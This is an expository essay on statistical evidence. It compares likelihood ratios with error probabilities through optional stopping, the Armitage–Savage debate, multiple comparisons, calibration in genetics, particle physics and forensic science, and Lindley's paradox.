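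The laboratory can avoid the problem by using only the differences. The distribution of d does not depend on the patient's true value, and the ratio based on d alone is √2 × exp(−d²/4). Its logarithm averages −0.15 per patient, so the combined ratio increasingly favours H0 as patients are added, as it should. H0 and H1 now each give a single distribution for the data, so the 1/k bound applies again. Fitting the patients' values had inflated the ratio by a factor of √2 per patient, or about 10¹⁵ for 100 patients. Lew's count of different values serves the same purpose in Birnbaum's example, but not every model has such a convenient quantity.

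### Fitting again at every look

A researcher testing whether the mean μ of normal measurements is 0 can take them one at a time and refit the alternative after each one. The usual 5% cut-off, a sample mean 1.96 standard errors from 0, corresponds to a maximised likelihood ratio of exp(1.96²/2) = 6.8. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* lists how often a researcher who checks after every observation reaches this cut-off when μ is 0.

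| Observations | Chance of having reached 1.96 standard errors | Best-fitting mean if she reaches it on the last observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 1 | |

If she had compared 0 with one other mean chosen in advance, Ville's inequality would have kept the chance of ever reaching a ratio of 6.8 below 15%, however many observations she took. With refitting, the chance is 19% after only 10 observations, because the alternative changes as the data accumulate. As the last column shows, the alternative that reaches this ratio has a mean of 0.62 after 10 observations and 0.06 after 1,000. In the betting analogy, the gambler rewrites all her earlier bets after each new result, so her fortune is no longer the outcome of fair bets.

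The probability of having reached 1.96 rises slowly as observations accumulate, which affects how much an actual report should worry a reader. In an example that Mayo uses, a researcher first reaches 1.96 at observation 169. Someone who ignores the repeated checks would report a p-value of 0.05, but the probability of having reached 1.96 by then is about 0.4.

In *Discussion of Papers on the Foundation of Statistical Science*, Steffen Lauritzen puts a far more extreme case to Royall. A "manipulating scientist" keeps sampling until the mean is more than 10 standard errors from 0. He stops after 100 observations with a mean of 1.1, which is 11 standard errors. The likelihood function is the same as if he had planned 100 observations, and the maximised ratio is about 2 × 10²⁶. Lauritzen observes that the scientist is certain to get such a result eventually even if μ is 0, so misleading evidence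 has probability 1.

That is true, but if μ is 0, the median number of observations he needs has more than 10²⁰ digits, and the chance of finishing within 100 observations is less than 1 in 10²⁰. His result would therefore be overwhelming evidence against 0, even for a statistician who took the plan into account. The objection is stronger with a threshold of two standard errors, because real studies can reach it.

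### Armitage's question to Savage

Statisticians argued over this case in London in the summer of 1959, at a meeting where the American Bayesian L. J. Savage was the main speaker. *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962) records the discussion. Savage held that the rule for stopping an experiment has no bearing on what the data show. He criticised significance tests because a researcher who keeps collecting data long enough can reach any level of significance.

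Peter Armitage, an expert on medical trials with repeated looks at the data, agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule but thought this counted against them. If a man stops sampling only when the data are far enough from his hypothesis, Armitage said, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that". He then asked whether Bayesian methods had the same fault. If all values of μ are equally probable beforehand, their probabilities after seeing the data form a normal curve around the sample mean. When the sample mean is two standard errors from 0, 0 lies as far into the tail of this curve as the 5% test implies. By sampling long enough, a researcher could push 0 as far into the tail as he liked.

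Savage answered that this was "surely" impossible, like building a perpetual-motion machine. He imagined an urn of four balls, either three red and one black or three black and one red. Someone who wants to prove that most are red draws one ball at a time, replacing each, until the likelihood ratio in favour of mostly red exceeds 10. Each red ball multiplies the ratio by 3 and each black ball divides it by 3, so he needs a lead of three red balls, which gives a ratio of 27. If the urn really has three black balls, his chance of ever reaching that lead is 1/27. Savage noted that general principles guarantee that this chance is at most 1/10.

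The two possible contents of the urn are simple hypotheses fixed in advance, whereas Armitage had asked about an unknown mean. Mayo calls the answer "a bit of sleight of hand" and says that Savage never returned to Armitage's example. In the transcript, however, Savage goes on to discuss normal observations with an unknown μ and a broad prior distribution around 0. He says that if μ is in fact negative, the probability of raising someone's odds that μ is positive by a factor of 10 is at most 1/10.

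This limit holds only on average over the negative values of μ, weighted by the prior. Savage conceded that if μ is only very slightly negative, a determined experimenter is almost sure to succeed. He thought this harmless, because the person with that prior "felt very sure at the outset that µ was not close to 0". But Armitage asked about the case where μ is exactly 0. The experimenter is then certain to succeed in misleading people, but a smooth prior gives that single value no weight, so it does not affect the average. Armitage's flat prior also falls outside Savage's theorem. Its weights over an infinite line cannot add up to 1, which breaks the same step of the proof that fitting breaks.

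A Bayesian can protect the value 0 by giving it its own prior probability and spreading the rest over other values. Suppose the rest follows a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. After 1,000 observations and a sample mean 1.96 standard errors from 0, the maximised ratio is still 6.8 against H0, but the averaged ratio is about 4.6 in favour of H0. If μ is 0, the averaged ratio has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching 10 against H0.

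Cox objected at the meeting that using such a prior means answering a different question. With very many observations and a sample mean close to 0, the only serious alternatives to 0 lie in a narrow band around it, and the prior puts hardly any probability there. Using it has therefore "partly prejudged the issue" of whether the data are consistent with 0. Savage agreed that simple priors often misrepresent what people think, but he did not accept this as a reason to use a procedure that conflicts with every possible prior.

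George Barnard surprised Savage more. Savage had learned from him in 1952 that stopping rules are irrelevant, an idea he at first found scandalous. Barnard now said that this applied only to a choice among stated simple hypotheses, and that the stopping rule matters when a researcher has a single hypothesis and no specified alternatives. His example was someone who tests for extrasensory perception until he reaches a significance level of 1 in 10,000. Barnard said that a statistician who knows this should look at how long it took and treat a long wait as very weak evidence. Savage replied that the alternative here was clear enough, namely a score slightly above chance.

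Even a list of simple hypotheses fixed in advance gives less protection against misleading evidence as it gets longer. *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* quotes a 1963 result by D. F. Kerridge for hypotheses that start out equally probable. With m hypotheses, the chance that the true one ends with a probability of p or less is at most (m − 1)p/(1 − p), whatever the stopping rule. For p = 1/11, this limit is 10% with two hypotheses, 50% with six and 100% with eleven.

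### Is the trick deck a problem about evidence or about belief?

Royall saw no need to correct the ratio of 52. He argued that someone who turns over the ace of diamonds and still thinks the deck is normal has strong evidence for the trick deck, but that this evidence is outweighed by her prior belief against it.

The arithmetic partly supports him. Suppose she thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of a trick deck, with all 52 kinds equally probable. The probability of a deck of 52 aces of diamonds was then 1 in 5,200, and the draw raises it by a factor of 52, to 1%. But the probability that the deck is a trick of any kind was 1% before the draw and is still 1%. The card rules out the 51 other trick decks but doesn't change the probability that the deck is normal. A ratio of 52 is misleading only if someone takes it as evidence that the deck is not normal. Royall's comment that "we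 will always claim to have found strong evidence that it is not" is easy to read that way, although he also noted that evidence for one deck over another is not evidence against the normal deck considered alone.

This defence relies on prior probabilities, which Royall wanted to keep separate from evidence. Mayo (2014), in *Why the Law of Likelihood is bankrupt*, gives further reasons to reject it. If one researcher states a hypothesis before the trial and another finds it by searching the results, its prior and likelihood ratio are the same in both cases. But Mayo thinks the second researcher has tested it much less well, because searching makes a study less able to expose a false hypothesis, however plausible it is. She adds that people find after-the-fact explanations easy to believe, so they may not give them low priors, and that the person who has to supply the prior is the one most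 likely to favour a pet theory.

A Bayesian could answer the first point by saying that a prediction is informative. Someone who names the ace of diamonds before the draw may know something about the deck, so the priors should differ. This argument is reasonable for card tricks, but it is less convincing when two medical teams have the same background knowledge and one happened to write its hypothesis down first.

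Other likelihoodists try to limit which hypotheses a researcher may compare. In a comment under Mayo's post, Lew argued that the law of likelihood applies only within a single statistical model. A researcher then could not compare the hypothesis that a coin is fair with the hypothesis that each toss had to land as it did, because the model for a coin gives every toss the same probability of heads. The philosopher Greg Gandenberger asked what prevents someone from enlarging the model to include both hypotheses. Lew answered that an enlarged model would have to give a probability to every result for every value of its parameters. Cox and Hinkley's example meets this reasonable requirement, with 101 fully specified hypotheses in one model.

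Likelihoodists can still defend the method by reporting ratios only for stated pairs of hypotheses and never inferring from them that H0 is false. The ratio of 52 is then correct but tells us very little. Mayo then asks why likelihoodists cite the 1/k bound at all. If the method's merit is that it seldom produces misleading evidence when both hypotheses are fixed in advance, she sees no reason to let researchers give up that protection by choosing hypotheses after seeing the data.

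### Many comparisons in one trial

Clinical trials raise the same problem without any trick hypotheses. In *The Likelihood as Statistical Evidence in Multiple Comparisons in Clinical Trials*, Korn and Freidlin (2006) accept that the likelihood ratio summarises the evidence for one simple, predetermined hypothesis against another. They argue that it does not directly address subgroups, multiple outcome variables, interim looks or hypotheses that the data suggested. Bickel summarises their clinical examples as showing that the ratio can often mislead in these settings unless researchers supplement it with adjusted p-values, or with posterior probabilities based on strong enough priors.

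Suppose a trial of a useless treatment has 20 separate subgroups, and the researcher computes a likelihood ratio for each. If she fixed the effect size in advance, the chance of a ratio of 8 or more is at most 2.1% in a large subgroup (from the bump function), and up to 34% in at least one of the 20. If she instead fits the effect size to each subgroup's data, those chances are 4.1% and 57%. To keep the chance of any false alarm to about 5%, she would need to require a maximised ratio of about 97 in a subgroup, compared with 6.8 for a single comparison.

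Lisa Strug and Susan Hodge, who also wrote about multiple comparisons in 2006, emphasised the role of error probabilities in planning a study. Bickel argued in 2012 that researchers should not compare a simple H0 with a composite alternative. By 2014 he acknowledged that scientists still need that comparison, especially when they test many hypotheses.

The physician and statistician Steven Goodman rejected all such adjustments. *Philosophy-laden meta-statistics* (2016) quotes him as writing in 1999 that changing a measure of evidence for reasons "that have nothing to do with the data defies scientific sense". Mayo replies there that, for an error statistician, the number of comparisons has a lot to do with the data. Goodman's view is easier to defend when the researcher publishes all 20 ratios, since readers can then see the 19 unimpressive ones. If she publishes only the highest, they cannot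 tell whether she looked at one subgroup or 20.

Likelihoods alone can also take the search into account. Let H0 be the hypothesis that no subgroup responds, and let H1 be the hypothesis that exactly one of the 20 does, with an effect fixed in advance and equal weight on each subgroup. The likelihood ratio of H1 to H0 is then the average of the 20 separate ratios. If one subgroup has a ratio of 97 and the others have ratios near zero, the average is about 4.9. Because H1 is now a single distribution chosen before the trial, the chance that this average reaches k under H0 is again at most 1/k.

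## How do genetics, particle physics and forensic science calibrate likelihood ratios?

Geneticists looking for a disease gene can test positions all along the chromosomes, and physicists looking for a new particle can test hundreds of possible masses, so both routinely fit the alternative hypothesis to the data. Forensic scientists can fix their hypotheses in advance, such as whether two pieces of glass came from the same window, but they often don't know how probable the measurements are under either hypothesis. Researchers in all three fields had to find out how much evidence a likelihood ratio of a given size provides.

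### Genetic linkage

Two genes are linked if they lie so close together on a chromosome that a parent usually passes them on together. Geneticists measure linkage by the recombination fraction, r, the probability that the two genes a child gets from one parent come from different grandparents. It is 1/2 for unlinked genes (H0) and near 0 for genes that are very close together.

Most families are too small to show whether two genes are linked, so evidence accumulates slowly. In 1955 the geneticist Newton Morton, in *Sequential Tests for the Detection of Linkage*, applied Wald's sequential test, which lets researchers add families as they find them. He used the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, now called the LOD score (for "logarithm of the odds"), because researchers can sum the scores of separate families.

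One of his designs uses families with two children and tests r = 0.1 against no linkage. The probability that the children are either alike in both traits or different in both is r² + (1 − r)², which is 0.82 if r is 0.1 and 0.5 if the genes are unlinked. A family with this result multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.82/0.5 = 1.64 and adds 0.21 to the LOD score. A family whose children are alike in only one trait multiplies the ratio by 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 and subtracts 0.44. The researcher declares linkage at a LOD score of 3, a ratio of 1,000, which takes at least 14 families. At −2 she concludes that the genes are not closely linked. On average the test needs 31 families if r is 0.1 and 18 if the genes are unlinked, whereas the best test with a fixed number of families needs 59.

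A threshold of 1,000 gives a Type I error rate of about 0.001 for one pair of genes. Morton chose it because he wanted fewer than 5% of reported linkages to be false, since "a misleading linkage map is worse than no linkage map at all". He estimated that two genes picked at random have a 5% chance of being linked, so there are 19 unlinked pairs for every linked one. If P is the average probability of detecting a real linkage, the share of reported linkages that are false is

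19α / (19α + P).

The test above detects 39% of linkages, averaged over all values of r below 1/2. With α = 0.001, the share of reported linkages that are false is 0.019/0.409, or 4.6%. With α = 0.05, nearly half would be false even if the test detected every real linkage.

People often mistake the likelihood ratio of 1,000 for odds of 1,000 to 1. For example, *A recurrent F8 mutation (c.6046C>T) causing hemophilia A* describes a LOD score above 3 as "1000 to 1 odds" against a chance result. With Morton's prior odds of 1 to 19, a ratio of 1,000 gives posterior odds of about 53 to 1 in favour of linkage.

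Nor is 1 in 1,000 the false-positive rate in general, because that rate depends on how the researcher arrived at the score:

| How the researcher reaches a LOD score of 3 | Chance if there is no linkage |
|---|---|
| Fixes r in advance and checks after every family | At most 1 in 1,000 |
| Fixes r in advance and looks once | Typically about 1 in 10,000 |
| Fits r to the data at one position and looks once | About 1 in 10,000 |
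| Fits r and searches every position in the genome | About 1 in 10 |

The top row is Ville's inequality, and the second comes from calculations Morton cites. The third uses Wilks's theorem, which puts a maximised ratio of 1,000 at √(2 ln 1,000) = 3.7 standard errors, and counts only one tail because r cannot exceed 1/2. The last row follows from the thresholds Eric Lander and Leonid Kruglyak proposed in *Genetic dissection of complex traits* (1995) to prevent "a flood of false positive claims". They called a LOD score of 3.3 significant because chance produces one that high in only 1 of 20 scans of the whole genome. The error rate for that score at a single position is about 1 in 20,000, so a scan is equivalent to roughly 1,000 independent tests. Multiplying by the same factor raises the error rate for a score of 3 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10. They also called a score of about 1.9 "suggestive",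 since chance produces one such score per scan on average.

Morton's threshold worked better for diseases caused by a single gene, because that gene must lie somewhere in the genome and its signal can be stronger than the false ones. A scan for a trait with many small causes may contain no real signal strong enough to detect. Morton (1998), in *Significance levels in complex inheritance*, still called a score of 3 necessary but "not sufficient" for a reliable result, and thought a threshold of 4 needlessly strict.

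Even a threshold of 3.3 does not suit every analysis. *On the choice of linkage statistics* compares three versions of the maximum LOD score on simulated data without linkage. A score of 2 or more appeared somewhere in the genome in 31% of scans with one version and almost 50% with the other two, and the thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate ranged from 2.89 to 3.23. Many researchers therefore compute a threshold for the families they study. *Whole-genome sequencing identifies functional noncoding variation in SEMA3C that cosegregates with dyslexia* describes 1,000 simulations of genes passing at random down the family tree of a large family with dyslexia. About 5% produced a score above 3.44, which became the threshold.

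A simulation can give a reliable error rate only if it matches the trait being studied. Szymczak, Simpson and colleagues (2014), in *False-positive rates in two-point parametric linkage analysis*, tested two artificial traits unconnected to the genetic markers. When they assigned the trait to people at random, they found few false positives. When the trait ran in families through many simulated genes, more than 80% of 50 data sets produced at least one false "genome-wide significant" score. The second trait violated the assumptions behind the threshold because relatives resembled one another for reasons the analysis did not model.

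### Particle physics

Physicists often look for a new particle as a bump in a histogram of masses. H0 is that known processes (the background) produced all the events. The alternative adds a bump of unknown size at mass m. For each mass, they find the size that fits best and compute

q(m) = 2 ln(maximised likelihood ratio at m).

If the mass was fixed in advance, Wilks's theorem gives the distribution of q under H0, and √q is the number of standard deviations, or sigma, by which the data exceed the background. Physicists report this number or the matching p-value instead of the ratio. Cousins (2018), in *Lectures on Statistics in Theory*, notes that physicists still consider p-values essential despite a large literature attacking them.

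Particle physicists conventionally require five sigma to claim a discovery, which corresponds to a maximised likelihood ratio of about 270,000. According to *On the Statistical Interpretation of Discoveries in LHC Data* (2026), the probability that the background alone would fluctuate that far is about 1 in 3.5 million. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons, 2026) traces the convention to a 1968 survey by Arthur Rosenfeld, who wanted to explain why so many newly announced particles had failed to reappear. He estimated that physicists were inspecting histograms with at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. A four-sigma fluctuation has a probability of 1 in 32,000, so chance alone should produce several a year, as well as more than a hundred three-sigma fluctuations. It should produce a five-sigma fluctuation about once in 35 years.

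Grosso and colleagues also retell a story from the physicist Luis Alvarez about a program that hid an experimenter's real histogram among a hundred simulated ones containing no particle. The first experimenter to try it picked two of the simulated histograms as significant and dismissed his own.

Physicists can now calculate, for a single search, the number of chances for a false bump, which Rosenfeld could only guess at. The local p-value is the chance of an excess at least as large as the one observed, at the observed mass, and the global p-value is the chance of such an excess anywhere in the range. The trial factor is the global p-value divided by the local one. Wilks's theorem does not give the global p-value, because under H0 there is no particle and so the mass parameter has no meaning.

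One could simulate the experiment without a particle many times and record the highest peak in each run, but Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, point out that a five-sigma peak would require about ten million runs. They use a shortcut based on work by the statistician Robert Davies. As m increases, the curve q(m) wanders up and down. If it is above a level c anywhere, it either started above c or rose through c at some point. Therefore

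global p-value ≤ local p-value + N(c),

where N(c) is the average number of times the curve rises through c under H0. The curve crosses a low level several times in almost every run, so about 100 simulations are enough to estimate N there. Davies's theory then gives N at high levels, because N(c) falls in proportion to e^(−c/2) when the size of the bump is the only fitted parameter.

In Gross and Vitells's example, the curve rises through 0.5 an average of 4.34 times. Five sigma corresponds to c = 25, and

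N(25) = 4.34 × e^(−12.25) = 0.000021.

The local p-value is 0.00000057 (twice the usual figure, because the example allows dips as well as bumps), so the trial factor is about 37. A local excess of five sigma therefore has a global significance of about 4.3 sigma. The trial factor grows with the height of the peak, so subtracting a fixed number of sigma does not correct for the search. *Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2026) finds that a global significance of three sigma requires a local one of about 3.8 in a typical search for a peak.

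The ATLAS experiment announced the Higgs boson in 2012 with a local significance of 5.9 sigma, a p-value of 1.7 × 10⁻⁹. ATLAS had searched for it at masses from 110 to 600 GeV. Allowing for that range multiplied the p-value by about 100, to 1.7 × 10⁻⁷, or 5.1 sigma.

The trial factor correction applies to discovering a particle but not to ruling one out. If a particle has only one mass, a physicist who excludes it at one mass after another, with a 5% error rate each time, can make at most one false exclusion. Exclusions therefore need only 95% confidence.

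Physicists have no settled rule for how much of the searching a correction should cover. Grosso and colleagues remark that a three-sigma bump may impress the student who scanned one histogram but not the head of an experiment that publishes hundreds of searches. Physicists usually correct only for the range of masses in the published analysis. They rely on the strict five-sigma threshold to cover the rest, but they usually apply it to the local significance, which is calculated before the correction. Grosso and colleagues would apply it to the global significance, calculated after the correction, so that every search has the same margin to cover the rest. They also warn that the number of places examined is hard to see in a machine-learning search, because a flexible model can fit a chance fluctuation anywhere in the data. Physicists can still calibrate such a search by simulation, but they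 may have to retrain the model for every simulated experiment.

*Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) gives a reason for requiring five sigma that applies however many places physicists search. They may have underestimated the uncertainty in the background. The number of sigma is roughly the size of the excess divided by that uncertainty, so if the true uncertainty is several times larger, a three-sigma excess may be insignificant. Running more simulations will not reveal the mistake if they all use the same wrong background.

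As an example of a smaller excess that disappeared, *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) describes one near 750 GeV, which ATLAS and a second experiment, CMS, saw at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma before they collected more data. No departure from the established theory has passed five sigma at the Large Hadron Collider, so no false claim of new physics there has met that threshold. But the error rate across the whole field is unknown, because nobody knows how many histograms physicists have looked at.

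### Forensic science

A forensic scientist reports how much more probable the measurements are if two items share a source (H1) than if they come from different sources (H0). For a DNA profile from a good sample, the probabilities come from population genetics. For voices, faces and shoe prints, scientists have to estimate the probabilities from examples.

Forensic scientists call a likelihood-ratio system calibrated if, for every value k, it reports k exactly k times as often for same-source pairs as for different-source pairs. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013) put this as "the LR of the LR is the LR" in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*. The trial of 17 patients satisfies this condition. For example, only 9 successes give a ratio of 4, and that result is four times as probable under H1 as under H0. Ratios computed from the correct probabilities are always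 calibrated, so if a system is not calibrated, its probabilities are wrong.

Scientists test a system by running it on pairs whose origin they know. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* describes the simplest version, for human examiners who give verdicts instead of numbers. This version divides the share of same-source pairs that receive a particular verdict by the share of different-source pairs that receive the same verdict.

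The same calculation works for the face comparisons in *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026). In a study by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 57 professional examiners each judged 20 pairs of photographs. They gave the verdict "strong support for same person" in 158 of 684 judgments of same-person pairs (23%) and in 4 of 456 judgments of different-person pairs (0.9%), which gives a likelihood ratio of about 26. Aggadi and colleagues also used a statistical model of all the examiners' answers to compute a ratio for each pair, and the highest was 27. They report that "strong support" implies a ratio of at least 10,000 on a European scale that assigns numbers to such phrases.

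They found the same gap in two European proficiency tests, where the highest ratio for any pair was 50. For that pair, 93% of examiners chose a phrase that implied a higher ratio. The evidence is limited because the test designers picked difficult pairs and the US study included only eight pairs of different people, but only a very large error could explain the difference between 26 and 10,000.

Computer systems usually start with a score for how similar two items are, and scientists use known cases to convert the score into a ratio. In van Leeuwen and Brümmer's method, the scores follow two normal curves with the same variance v, one with mean m₁ for same-speaker pairs and one with mean m₀ for different-speaker pairs. The conversion is

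ln(likelihood ratio) = a × score + b, where a = (m₁ − m₀)/v and b = −a(m₁ + m₀)/2.

If the means are 6 and 2 and the variance is 2, then a is 2 and b is −8. A score of 4, halfway between the means, gives a likelihood ratio of 1, and a score of 5 gives e², or about 7.4. A more flexible method sorts the known pairs by score and merges neighbouring groups until the share of same-source pairs never falls as the score rises. The share in each group then determines that group's likelihood ratio.

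Recalibration corrects the numbers but cannot restore information that the score has lost. Two shoe prints may be very similar because they came from the same shoe or because the shoe is a common model, and a score based only on their difference cannot distinguish these explanations. Garton, Ommen and colleagues (2020), in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*, show that a ratio based on such a score can favour one hypothesis when the ratio based on the full measurements favours the other. They argue that serious conflicts are rare and that the score usually understates the evidence.

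### The cost of a bad ratio

The usual measure of a system's performance is the log-likelihood-ratio cost. It assigns a penalty of log₂(1 + 1/R) to each same-source pair with reported ratio R, and log₂(1 + R) to each different-source pair, then averages the two groups' mean penalties. A system that always reports a ratio of 1 scores 1, and a perfect system scores 0. If two items come from different sources, the penalty is 1.6 for a reported ratio of 2 and 6.7 for a ratio of 100, so the measure heavily penalizes ratios that strongly support the wrong conclusion.

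The trial of 17 patients has an expected cost of 0.012. If an analyst squared every ratio, 9 successes would give a ratio of 16 instead of 4. The results would stay in the same order and every test based on them would have the same error rates, but the expected cost would rise to 0.016. Forensic scientists likewise separate the cost of poor discrimination from the cost of poor calibration. They recalibrate the system as well as the known cases allow, then attribute the remaining cost to poor discrimination and the reduction to poor calibration. When van Leeuwen and Brümmer fitted their method to 427,375 voice comparisons and tested it on ten million others, the average cost was 0.375, of which only 0.005 came from poor calibration.

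van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues (2024), in *An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science*, reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that 80 reported the cost. None of those on DNA did, although DNA analysts do report other measures, such as rates of misleading evidence. In speaker recognition the cost ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98. Different studies use such different data that van Lierop and colleagues could not say what a good value is.

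Calibration matters for glass evidence because the standard model assumes normal distributions, which fit glass poorly, so its raw ratios are far from calibrated. In *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, Vergeer (2026) trained the model as a neural network, using chemical measurements of 1,053 glass panels from casework at the Netherlands Forensic Institute and choosing parameters to minimise the cost instead of to fit the measurements. The average cost on panels not used in training was 0.034, against 0.15 for the best earlier system without recalibration, which other researchers had tested on similar German glass. The institute's existing system, which recalibrates its ratios afterwards, had an even lower cost of 0.022.

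In a typical run of Vergeer's system, poor calibration accounted for 30% of the cost, mostly because the highest ratios were too high. If the prior odds of a common source were 1 to 1,000 or lower, a user would have done better to ignore the system. Odds that low are plausible when the police have little other evidence against a suspect, and only a very high ratio could overcome them.

### Calibration and the bound on error rates

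Forensic calibration compares how often a system reports a value k under each hypothesis. The universal bound limits the probability that it reports k or more under H0 to at most 1/k. A calibrated system satisfies this bound for the same reason that ratios computed from the correct probabilities do.

Ratios can satisfy the bound without being calibrated. If a laboratory divided every correct ratio by 10, its ratios would stay well within the bound, but one reported as 4 should be 40. Calibration also doesn't determine the actual error rate, which can be far below 1/k, as it is in the trial of 17 patients.

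Forensic calibration is closer to calibration in weather forecasting. If half the known pairs share a source, then 80% of the pairs that a calibrated system gives a likelihood ratio of 4 will share a source.

High ratios are the hardest to check. A calibrated system gives a ratio of 10,000 or more to at most one different-source pair in 10,000, so testing this takes tens of thousands of pairs whose sources are known. Some developers therefore cap the ratio. *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification* describes a system that keeps its ratios between 1/1,000 and 1,000. The paper also reports that the ratio supported the wrong conclusion for 6.9% of fake images and 9.2% of real ones.

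All three fields use the likelihood ratio to rank results, and they interpret the ranking by finding how the ratio is distributed under known conditions. Geneticists simulate families without a linked gene, physicists simulate collisions without a new particle, and forensic scientists compare items whose source they know. Geneticists and physicists then need only a threshold, which they could set equally well on the LOD score, the ratio or the number of sigma. A court needs the ratio itself to be right, because jurors may combine it with the other evidence. All three methods depend on how closely the known conditions resemble the case at hand, which is why *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (2026) recommends testing a system on texts as similar as possible to the disputed one.

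## Why do critics deny that error probabilities measure evidence?

Geneticists and physicists use error probabilities to decide how high a likelihood ratio must be before they announce a discovery. Critics seldom object to this use, but they deny that an error probability measures how strongly the data in hand support one hypothesis over another. They point to tests that reject H0 on data favouring it, to p-values whose meaning changes with the sample size, and to calculations that depend on instruments that were never used. They also cite a theorem that seems to show that anyone who accepts two modest principles must give up error probabilities as measures of evidence.

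### Rejecting H0 on data that favour it

In the trial of 17 patients, the test of size 0.038 rejects H0 if there are 7 or more successes. But 7 successes are 64 times as probable under H0 (θ = 0.2) as under the alternative (θ = 0.8), so someone who began at even odds would give H0 a probability of 98% after seeing them. If H0 is true, 93% of the test's rejections come from 7 or 8 successes, and both results favour H0.

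The problem gets worse as the sample grows. For two normal means d standard errors apart, the one-sided 5% test rejects H0 when the sample mean is at least 1.645 standard errors above the mean under H0. The likelihood ratio at that cut-off is exp(1.645d − d²/2), which is below 1 when d exceeds 3.29. The table uses means half a standard deviation apart.

| Observations | d | β of the 5% test | Likelihood ratio at the cut-off |
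|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.20 | 2.7 |
| 64 | 4 | 0.009 | 0.24 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.0004 | 0.014 |

With 100 observations, a sample mean near the cut-off is unusual under H0, but it is about 70 times rarer under H1.

Error statisticians can reply that a researcher need not keep α at 5%. She can lower it as the sample grows, or choose the cut-off that minimises kα + β, which is a likelihood ratio of k. With k = 1, she never rejects H0 on data that favour it. Her cut-off with 64 observations then moves from 1.645 standard errors to 2, halfway between the two means, and α and β are both 0.023. With 17 patients, it moves from 7 successes to 9.

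This reply works, but it is a large concession, because the likelihood ratio now determines the decision and α is whatever results. A likelihoodist could accept every such test and still deny that α is the measure of evidence. The error statistician can answer that α and β still differ greatly between experiments with the same k, as they do between the two urns and the medical trial, and that a reader would want to know them.

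Another reply is that rejecting "0.2 or less" supports only "more than 0.2", so the example is wrong to treat it as support for θ being 0.8. The rejection itself is sensible, because seven successes in 17 is 41%, and that result is about seven times as probable if θ is 0.41 as it is if θ is 0.2. But this reply works only if θ can take values between 0.2 and 0.8. If there are just two urns, one with θ at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, the researcher has to change α.

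### The same p-value at different sample sizes

The p-value for 9 successes in 17 patients is 0.0026. The econometrician Aris Spanos analysed an example from particle physics with almost the same p-value. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 were of a type that should make up 20% of collisions under H0. The observed share is 20.17%, three standard errors above 20%, which gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0027.

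Suppose the alternative to H0 in each case is that all values of θ from 0 to 1 are equally probable. Every possible count then has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). For the patients this is 1/18, or 0.056, compared with 0.0021 under H0, so the likelihood ratio is 27 against H0. For the collisions, the ratio is about 8 in favour of H0, even though the p-value is nearly the same.

This is Lindley's paradox, named after the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley. However small the p-value, a large enough sample with that p-value will favour H0 over an alternative spread out in this way. Kager and Meester show why with a coin that H0 says is fair. If the number of heads is u standard deviations from half the tosses, then

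likelihood ratio ≈ √(π/2n) × exp(u²/2).

The p-value depends only on u, whereas the ratio also depends on n. For several numbers of tosses, Kager and Meester looked for the count of heads that gives a ratio closest to 1, so that the data favour neither hypothesis:

| Tosses | Heads | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 0.057 |
| 1,000 | 460 | 0.012 |
| 10,000 | 4,852 | 0.0032 |
| 1,000,000 | 498,172 | 0.00026 |

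Even a five-sigma result can be nearly neutral evidence. In another of their examples, a coin lands heads 49,999,214,176 times in 100 billion tosses. That is 4.97 standard deviations from half, but the likelihood ratio still slightly favours a fair coin. This is because the observed share of heads, 49.9992%, is much closer to 50% than to nearly every value the alternative allows.

Critics also make the argument using the strongest possible alternative, which answers the objection that an alternative covering everything from 0 to 1 is a weak competitor. If a sample mean is 1.96 standard errors from its H0 value, for a two-sided p-value of 0.05, the maximised likelihood ratio is 6.8. This means that no fixed alternative predicted the data more than 6.8 times as well as H0 did. The maximum is 27.6 for a p-value of 0.01 and about 225 for 0.001. Kager and Meester consider a ratio of 6.8 unconvincing,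 and it is below the 8 that likelihoodists call moderately strong. With a ratio of 6.8, someone who began at even odds between H0 and the best-fitting alternative would still give H0 a probability of 13%.

The ceiling of 6.8 comes from the shape of the normal curve and doesn't hold for all data. Five white balls in a row have probability 1/32 if the urn is half white, so the p-value is 0.031, and the likelihood ratio favoring an all-white urn over a half-white one is 32. For a normal mean, the same one-sided p-value allows a ratio of at most 5.7. This further weakens the p-value as a measure of evidence, because the largest ratio a given p-value allows varies from one model to another.

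### Do p-values exaggerate the evidence?

Critics often sum up these comparisons by saying that p-values exaggerate the evidence against H0. Mayo answers that this assumes a likelihood ratio or a posterior probability is the right standard, which is the point in dispute. She cites the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares the critics to someone who replaces a minimum height of six feet for police recruits with a minimum weight of six stone.

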